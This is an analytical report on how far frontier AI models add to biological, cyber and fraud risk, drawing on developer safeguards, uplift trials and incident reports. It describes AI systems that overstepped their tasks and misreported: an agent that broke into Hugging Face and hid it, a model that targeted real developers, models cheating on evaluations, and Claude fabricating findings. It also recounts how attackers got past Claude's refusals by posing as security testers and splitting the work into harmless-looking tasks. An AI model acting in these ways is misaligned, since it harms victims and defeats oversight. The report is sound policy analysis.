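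Some tests also stop being informative. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for the High biological threshold may be saturated, meaning that models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. It is retiring another biological test partly because some early versions of the model found a clue to the answer in the name of a computer setting. Cyber tests have similar problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects the model remembered some old software flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, then recalled a different one and used it to break in.

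Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past screening, because a good score may not mean that the model's design would work. As far as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* could establish, the company's newest automated test for novel weapons dates from May 2026, so the September decision that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the upper threshold drew on no newer one. However, the company also had new judgements from experts who had worked with the model.

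Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and find that existing tests concentrate on planning and laboratory knowledge. They think the later physical stages have the highest potential consequences, but the field has no agreed AI tests for them. A developer that added more virology questions would still learn nothing about those stages.

Protection depends more on who can use a dangerous ability. Anterola and colleagues put this in a simple formula:

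Added harm under a given kind of release = s × added harm with public access

Here s is exposure, which equals 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's service and falls as the developer restricts access. In their rough calculation for cyberattacks, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68bn of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1bn a year, a developer would have to reduce s to about 0.015, or 1.5% of public exposure. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so the exact percentage means little, but the calculation shows that an auditor would want to know how many impostors pass the identity checks, how often users trick the model into answering, and how easily someone could steal it. Tests of a model's biological or cyber ability don't measure any of these.

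### Blocked answers and vetted users

Anthropic (2026) describes how the blocks work in layers, in a plan it first published in October 2024 with CBRN weapons particularly in mind. The company decides how much each group of users may do. Classifiers can stop an exchange while the model is still writing. Other software reviews conversations afterwards, perhaps with a model that needs little compute and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone finds a way round the blocks, staff try to close it quickly.

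Anthropic now applies this approach to both biology and cyber. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. When a user of the earlier Fable 5 set off a classifier, an older and weaker model answered instead, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The classifiers covered biology, cyber and the development of advanced AI models. They did not cover fraud, which would be hard to add because a scammer's request for a polite letter from a bank looks much like an honest one.

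Unvetted users can still do more in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1 will search source code for security flaws for any user, and all of Anthropic's large business customers can buy a tool built on Mythos 5.1 that finds flaws and suggests repairs. In biology, Anthropic restricts research that could serve either medicine or weapons, even though it judged the model to be below its upper threshold. Biologists can apply to a verification programme for fuller access. As of September, the equivalent programme for cyber defenders had not yet launched.

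OpenAI followed a similar order. In *Path to Astra*, it promised the most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could do defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses but would not write working attacks. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests more often from users flagged as potentially high-risk. For biology, it offers a specialised model to vetted developers and government partners.

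Developers have good reason to restrict models less on software than on biology. Programmers can often repair a flaw soon after a model finds it, so letting everyone search for flaws helps many defenders. Biologists have no comparable fix to distribute when they learn how a virus could become more dangerous. But the stricter rule on biology also blocks some legitimate scientists.

Developers also respond to uncertainty more cautiously for biological risks than for influence campaigns. Anthropic still applies its biological protections as a precaution, although it isn't sure that its models have crossed the lower threshold. In its one test on influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.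 Both judgements are defensible.

### Open-weight models

These blocks work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can copy it, retrain it and remove its refusals. In the formula above, s can then rise above 1.

A developer can instead try to remove the danger before release by keeping harmful material out of the training data. This is difficult for cyberattacks because much of hacking is ordinary programming put to bad use, and a developer can't remove programming from a model it wants people to use for programming.

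Careful selection of training data might work better for biology, where an attacker may need particular facts that a model could not easily work out. It is also the safeguard that users find hardest to undo after release. But a model that lacks a fact may still find it online or in a document that the user supplies, and biologists need much of the same knowledge for medicine. Researchers are still looking for ways to make a model forget dangerous biology so that a determined user can't restore it with a little retraining. Specialised biological tools are less protected than these models, since hardly any have safeguards.

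Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, the biological answers that Anthropic and OpenAI block today could be available within about a year from models that nobody monitors. The blocks would still delay access, but after that, even a developer's thorough testing of its own model would offer little protection. This is a stronger argument for biosecurity work outside the AI companies than any shortage of testing by those companies.

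### Government institutes and research priorities

Britain's AI Security Institute has been a prominent public tester of AI models' cyber abilities. Outsiders can use its results on the 32-step network attack to compare models from different companies, and Anterola and colleagues base their proposed common cyber threshold on these results. Under this proposal, a model would need stronger safeguards once testers could show that it sometimes completes the whole attack within a fixed computing budget.

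For Astra, the institute examined whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to touch and whether it could hide its reasoning. SecureBio, the non-profit that wants more attention to biology, did the outside biological testing that OpenAI reported. The institute's remit also includes biology, so this one card doesn't show that the British government leaves the subject to charities. Government testers have reason to keep biological results private, because a precise account of what a model gets right about a pathogen could help an attacker. Their published work therefore probably understates how much biological testing they do.

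Researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the result. They listed priorities for cyber and biology separately. For cyber, they wanted harder tests, tools that favour defenders, faster repair of flaws and shared reports of serious incidents. The biology list included shared filters for training data and worldwide screening of DNA orders, which an AI company can't carry out by itself.

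They took a different view of sexual images made with AI. They judged that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is companies not adopting common standards. A small number of new papers on the subject would therefore be weak evidence of neglect, because getting companies to use existing detection tools might help more than another study.

Biology is at an earlier stage. The first items on its list are studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities and practical limits on how much is too much. Anthropic's threshold of "significant" help and OpenAI's of "meaningful" help both depend on measuring how much the model adds.

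## Evidence on how far AI helps biological attackers

Studies of how much AI helps people with the kinds of work a biological attack would need have produced conflicting results. In 2025 a chatbot outscored nearly all the professional virologists who took a written test on laboratory problems. That summer, novices in a real laboratory who could use the same chatbot and several others finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet. Whether AI raises the danger of a biological attack depends on which result better predicts how much it would help a real attacker, and on how much newer models have changed.

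### An attack as a chain of steps

Peppin and colleagues borrow a simple model from a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson. A person has to intend harm, turn the intention into an idea and then into biological data, make a living agent from the data, test it and release it. The attack fails if any of these steps fails. In a shortened version:

Chance that an attempt succeeds = chance of a workable plan × chance of getting the materials × chance of making the agent × chance of releasing it effectively

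Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Without AI | AI perfects the plan | AI helps a lot with making the agent | AI helps a little with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable plan | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Making the agent | 5% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| Effective release | 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
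| Whole attempt | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 180 |

A chatbot that gave everybody a perfect plan would add little here, because most plans were already good enough. A step that succeeds 80% of the time can improve by a quarter at most, whereas one that succeeds 5% of the time could in principle improve twentyfold. So AI's effect depends heavily on whether it helps with the hardest step or only an easy one. But small gains at several steps also multiply, as in the last column, where AI raises the chance of success at each of three steps by a factor of only 1.4 and the whole attempt becomes almost three times as likely to succeed.

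The formula leaves out how many people try. If a helpful chatbot led twice as many people to make a serious attempt, the danger would double even if none of them became more capable. No trial has measured this effect, and it is hard to see how one could.

### Early trials and the virology test

Most early studies examined only how people plan an attack. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and chatbots write attack plans in groups. Each group was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Graders did not score the chatbot groups' plans significantly higher. RAND concluded that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk".

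That wording is a little strong for such a small study. The 45 participants worked in groups of three, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and with only 15 plans to compare, only a large difference would have stood out. Walsh advised readers to treat the RAND study and a similar one by OpenAI as a basis for better research, not as conclusive evidence. RAND's participants also used public chatbots, which refused some requests, so the trial tested the safeguards along with the models. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a less restricted model in its study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants' scores rose slightly, more for the experts than for the students, but not by a statistically significant amount.

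The models in those trials are long out of date. The Virology Capabilities Test, published by SecureBio and its partners in April 2025, gave a very different impression of newer models. It asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick every true one, so guessing earns very little. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got about 22% right, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help except AI or colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% and outscored 94% of the virologists. According to METR's (2026) post on the trial that followed, researchers then wanted to know whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

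Scores have kept rising. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models. Its own model, Beam, scored 52%, level with one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts and the best five scored within one percentage point of each other, so that test can no longer distinguish the leading models.

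### Novices at a keyboard and at a bench

Two trials published in February 2026 used many of the same 2025 models but got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, including the virology test, that they could do on paper or on a computer. Ten people from fields such as philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had some background in science and programming, did longer tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

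Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9. They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Almost 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But participants knew whether they had AI, and most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so people without AI may have given up early. That could explain part of the fourfold gap, but probably not most of it.

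Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested the question in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised controlled trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. For eight weeks they worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

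The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other measures mostly favoured AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also took about six days less on that task. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. After seeing the results, they pooled all the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to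 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

The gains did not multiply as they do in the invented table, probably because AI gave no advantage in one of the three core tasks, DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues put the combined advantage across all three at a factor of about 1.3. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, which compared staff with no laboratory experience on a harmless task. The results also slightly favoured AI, but with only about ten participants, the trial could do little more than test the method.

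### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

The Active Site result surprised people who follow the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median guess was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the novices most, expecting 30% and 40%. This is a reason for caution about expert judgements in this area, including judgements that an AI model would help greatly.

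The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result. For an imagined repeat in which the AI group was five times as likely to finish (25% compared with 5%), they put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate.

A fivefold gain at one step should make the whole chain five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters predicted a smaller increase, but they were counting accidents as well as attacks, and some possible attackers are governments or trained scientists who already have the skill. Their estimate is roughly what the chain would give if only a third of the risk came from people the AI could help in this way. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a large effect in a trial can mean a much smaller change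 in danger.

### Newer models and trained users

Later tests have mostly returned to written work. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for a difficult virology task as novices with only the internet. That is close to the fourfold gain Zhang and colleagues found. Separate teams have therefore produced reasonably good evidence that AI helps with written biology, though this help may not extend to laboratory work.

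In April 2026 Anthropic published two trials of its Mythos Preview model with trained people. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 using the model, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The model users' written procedures still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, according to *Section 2*, down from 6.6 with an Anthropic model released earlier that year, and nobody produced a complete procedure. In the second trial, on planning a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

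The most recent tests are Anthropic's, of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes detailed reviews of system cards, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Experts had 16 hours to work on one of two harmless stand-in problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model. In each exercise, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

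Those time savings are opinions rather than measurements, since the quoted results include no group that worked without the model. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. MCNAIR also complains that Anthropic's biological and chemical judgements on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, may have depended on fewer than ten experts. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 can't yet replace rare specialists, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that could.

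A little evidence also comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked them. Five cases don't show how common such use is, or that any of these people meant harm. But the users were all scientists, whereas both published laboratory trials recruited novices. Probably the largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes.

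### Why written tests, laboratory trials and attacks diverge

A novice in the lab faces problems that don't arise in a written test. Experts write the test questions in the correct technical terms, so the model is told exactly what the problem is. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Even on the written tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means the novices weren't getting as much help as the models could provide.

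The laboratory records are consistent with this. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, presumably because videos show hand movements. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

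A real attack could be harder or easier than the trial. An attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory in secret, whereas Active Site provided both for its participants. The trial also kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. On the other hand, an attacker could take years instead of eight weeks, work in the evenings, recruit someone with a relevant degree and be far more motivated than a student paid by the hour. So neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is an estimate of any real attacker's chance of success.

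*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between AI models' test scores and the danger they pose. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, also leads the Hewlett Foundation's study of part of that gap. About 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students, in fields such as biology, will write or correct laboratory procedures using either a leading AI model or a web search (UVA School of Data Science). The company Signature Science will score each procedure and then try it in a laboratory with harmless organisms, without knowing which group it came from.

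Because professionals will do the lab work, the study can show whether a procedure that scores well on paper works when they carry it out, but not whether the student who wrote it could have done so. A clear result would still be valuable, because companies and governments rely heavily on written scores. If those scores predicted success in the lab poorly, a developer would have less reason to treat a high score as a warning.

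### The case that the evidence is weak

Peppin and colleagues made this complaint most thoroughly, in late 2024. They accepted that a chatbot could supply information, but found no study that connected better information with the later steps of an attack. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They also found that specialised biological AI tools still underperformed in unexpected ways, even on core tasks, and that much of the data needed to improve them was expensive or private. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps in an attack, and warned readers not to take their review as a reason to dismiss the risk.

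Two reports from 2025 show that how far AI helps biological attackers depends heavily on the kind of AI. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March. Its committee looked mainly at whether specialised biological tools could design something dangerous and new. It judged that they could design simple biological molecules but not an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist. It also pointed out that somebody would still have to make whatever a tool designed. The committee thought there was time to monitor the technology and the data used to train it.

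Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey thought the danger was much closer in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. From long conversations with three general chatbots from 2024, they concluded that the models could already give accurate guidance on making a known biological agent, and that developers' safety tests had underestimated the risk. The conversations show what information the models can provide, but without a comparison group they don't show how much it would help somebody beyond what they could do without AI.

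Both reports could be right, because a chatbot may help a beginner copy an existing biological agent even if no tool can yet design a worse one. They also judged the danger by different standards, since Brent and McKelvey treated accurate guidance as a danger in itself, whereas the Academies gave more weight to whether anybody could make the result. Within months of the Academies' report, researchers had weakened its more reassuring finding by using a biological AI tool to generate a virus, though only one that infects bacteria.

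### Skill that people learn by practice

The main argument against the chatbot threat is that building biological weapons takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of weapons programmes, traces many of their failures to know-how that did not transfer well between teams. If government scientists struggled for this reason, a lone attacker with a chatbot should struggle more. OpenAI similarly judged in 2024 that its o1 models could not replace the hands-on skills that a non-expert would lack.

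*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and colleagues, SecureBio, 2026) responds that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before. American universities award about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields a year, so basic skill is far more common than the estimate of 30,000 people might suggest.

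They also claim that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills. Their argument depends on this, but outsiders can hardly check it because nobody could responsibly publish the proof. SecureBio also campaigns for more attention to biology.

Active Site's trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a well-stocked laboratory.

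A closer look at the trial further weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Participants began that task by choosing materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill. But many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

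In many cases the chatbots had given bad advice. The AI group therefore failed partly because the models of 2025 made mistakes about biology, which better models can fix, and not only because text can't teach manual skill. The 41% is an upper estimate, however, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway.

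### How quickly the trials age

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back and answer badly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is reasonable but untested, since they evaluated the models' answers without any new participants.

AI is also taking on more of the experimental work. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds, with the model proposing each change based on the results of real experiments. A novice in the 2025 trial had to notice a problem, describe it and decide whether to trust the AI's reply. An AI agent that plans the work and interprets the results takes over much of this, and could in time direct laboratory robots. The need for tacit knowledge would then be a weaker safeguard,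 because fewer steps would require a skilled person. But somebody would still have to own or hire the equipment, which gives suppliers and laboratories a chance to refuse.

If every trial that finds AI gave little help is dismissed as out of date by the time it appears, no trial could count as evidence against the danger. The same objection should apply to alarming results, because safeguards also change, and the AI group in the 2025 trial used models with their classifiers switched off. Old results are still useful when they identify the step that failed, as the reanalysis does, because researchers can then test new models on that step.

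In 2024, Peppin and colleagues found no good evidence that chatbots gave people better biological information than the internet did, but there is now plenty. They also found no evidence that this help extends to the later steps of an attack. That conclusion still stands, as the only sizeable laboratory trial found at most a modest effect. It is therefore more likely than it seemed in 2024 that AI raises the biological danger, particularly for people who already have some training, but nobody has shown that the increase is large.

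The most useful new evidence would come from repeating the Active Site trial with current models. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the actual 2026 figure were close to 25%, there would be a much stronger case for spending money meant for countering AI misuse on biosecurity.

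## Evidence on how far AI worsens cyberattacks and other misuse

Investigators can study real cases of AI-assisted cyberattacks as well as trials. People already use AI to break into computers, defraud strangers and make abusive images, while nobody has yet shown that AI helped anyone cause an outbreak. This is the strongest argument against putting biosecurity first. Its weight depends on how much of today's harm would have happened without AI, and researchers have studied how much difference AI makes more carefully for biology than for fraud or hacking.

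### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that rate, one operator could in principle supervise about two dozen such jobs at once.

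The operators had to check Claude's work because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. But the group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so others could copy its method.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Criminals apparently linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion gang, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's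 political opinions.

Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It had no comparison group for estimating how much AI helped, and it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Still, these cases are more direct evidence than test scores, because AI agents did this work against real victims.

Reports of AI misuse became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. In September, Google had not yet seen a cyberattack that ran from start to finish without people, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On 16 November, Google reported what it believes was the first. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that analysed newly published software patches to find the flaws they fixed, then automatically attacked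 websites, including French media and education sites.

The following week, Swiss authorities disclosed their first five cases of attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's computer security team had seen agents break into a large number of systems within hours. In December, Microsoft described an AI-assisted intruder who took over three servers at an internet provider in 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

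The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of this kind. Its 289 entries include deepfake scams as well as intrusions.

| Year | Reported attacks using AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The first column of figures partly reflects growing interest in the subject. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the entries, and it grades 33 as suspected. It also misses many cases. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, although one attacker may use several accounts. The rising share is better evidence of a real change, because extra reporting would raise it only if publishers favoured the most automated attacks.

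### More attempts, mostly by old methods

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the change to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. It says the attackers are exploiting only familiar kinds of weakness, such as missing login checks and passwords left in published code.

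Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula that helps to interpret this:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

The recent evidence is mainly about the number of attempted attacks. After the makers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Poor attempts can still do damage in large numbers. For example, if AI triples the number of attempts while each one's chance of success falls by a third, total harm doubles.

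Google also counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the makers knew about them, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes attacks made without AI, and August may have been unusual. But Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* had already described one attack program that the company believes someone developed with AI to exploit an unknown flaw, so some of the rise may well come from AI.

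The evidence that AI has raised the danger is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because AI can do harm in cyber just by making a well-known kind of attack easier to carry out, while in biology it would first have to help people through several physical steps. However, nobody has measured how much less hacking there would be without AI.

### What independent tests found

Attackers may become more capable as they gain access to better models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, which would take a person about 20 hours. The first version tested completed it in three of ten attempts,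 while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, also completed a second in three of ten. No model had solved the second before. GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten attempts. AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

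These tests have weaknesses similar to those of the biological tests. The simulated networks have no defenders, and models start with access to the network and are not penalised for setting off alarms. The two newest models solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure their limits. In July 2026 AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Even so, breaking into a practice network is much closer to breaking into a real one than answering a virology question is to growing a virus.

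Sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic had found no malicious cyber use of its Mythos or Fable models by August, which gives the sceptics some support. The attackers in its case studies used older, weaker models and organised them well, so the danger from the strongest models is still largely a forecast.

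The forecast may be tested soon. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November. But AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the open model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models.

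In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI models attacked victims that nobody had told them to attack, so neither incident was misuse. The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July and tried to hide what it had done. In a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. One of them refused its malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These failures strengthen the case for controlling AI systems better. They bear on misuse only indirectly, by showing that models can use their hacking skills outside a simulation.

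### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and private messages secure. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

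The weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to such standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Everyone else will have to move too, and old equipment in hospitals and power stations can be slow to replace.

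The companies were looking for weaknesses in order to fix them, so this wasn't misuse. It is stronger evidence of ability than a test score because the weaknesses are real. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported a milder result in July, when Mythos Preview helped its researchers find better attacks on two schemes without endangering any system in use. Within five months, AI-assisted research had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so a hostile one may do the same, and it wouldn't need a pathogen or a laboratory bench to use them.

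Willison (2026) quotes a more hopeful view from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and could test the new ones thoroughly first. Green wrote this before the December disclosure, and he acknowledged that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. The post-quantum standards have held so far.

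### Fraud

The FBI's total of $16.6bn in reported losses from internet crime in 2024 is a lower bound, because many victims never file a complaint. Anterola and colleagues cite a global estimate of about $500bn a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100bn to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. It counts spending on defence as harm, so the total could rise when a bank buys better fraud checks.

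Neither figure separates crimes that used AI from those that did not, and the trend doesn't show how much AI added to losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $3.5bn in 2019 to $10.3bn in 2022, and almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT was released. AI may explain some of the further rise to $16.6bn, but criminals were clearly able to increase their takings without it.

AI's effect is easier to judge in individual cases. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25m after a video call in which all the colleagues were deepfakes. AI made that deception possible, but criminals can steal just as much with older methods. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man used forged invoices and emails to steal more than $100m from Google and Facebook.

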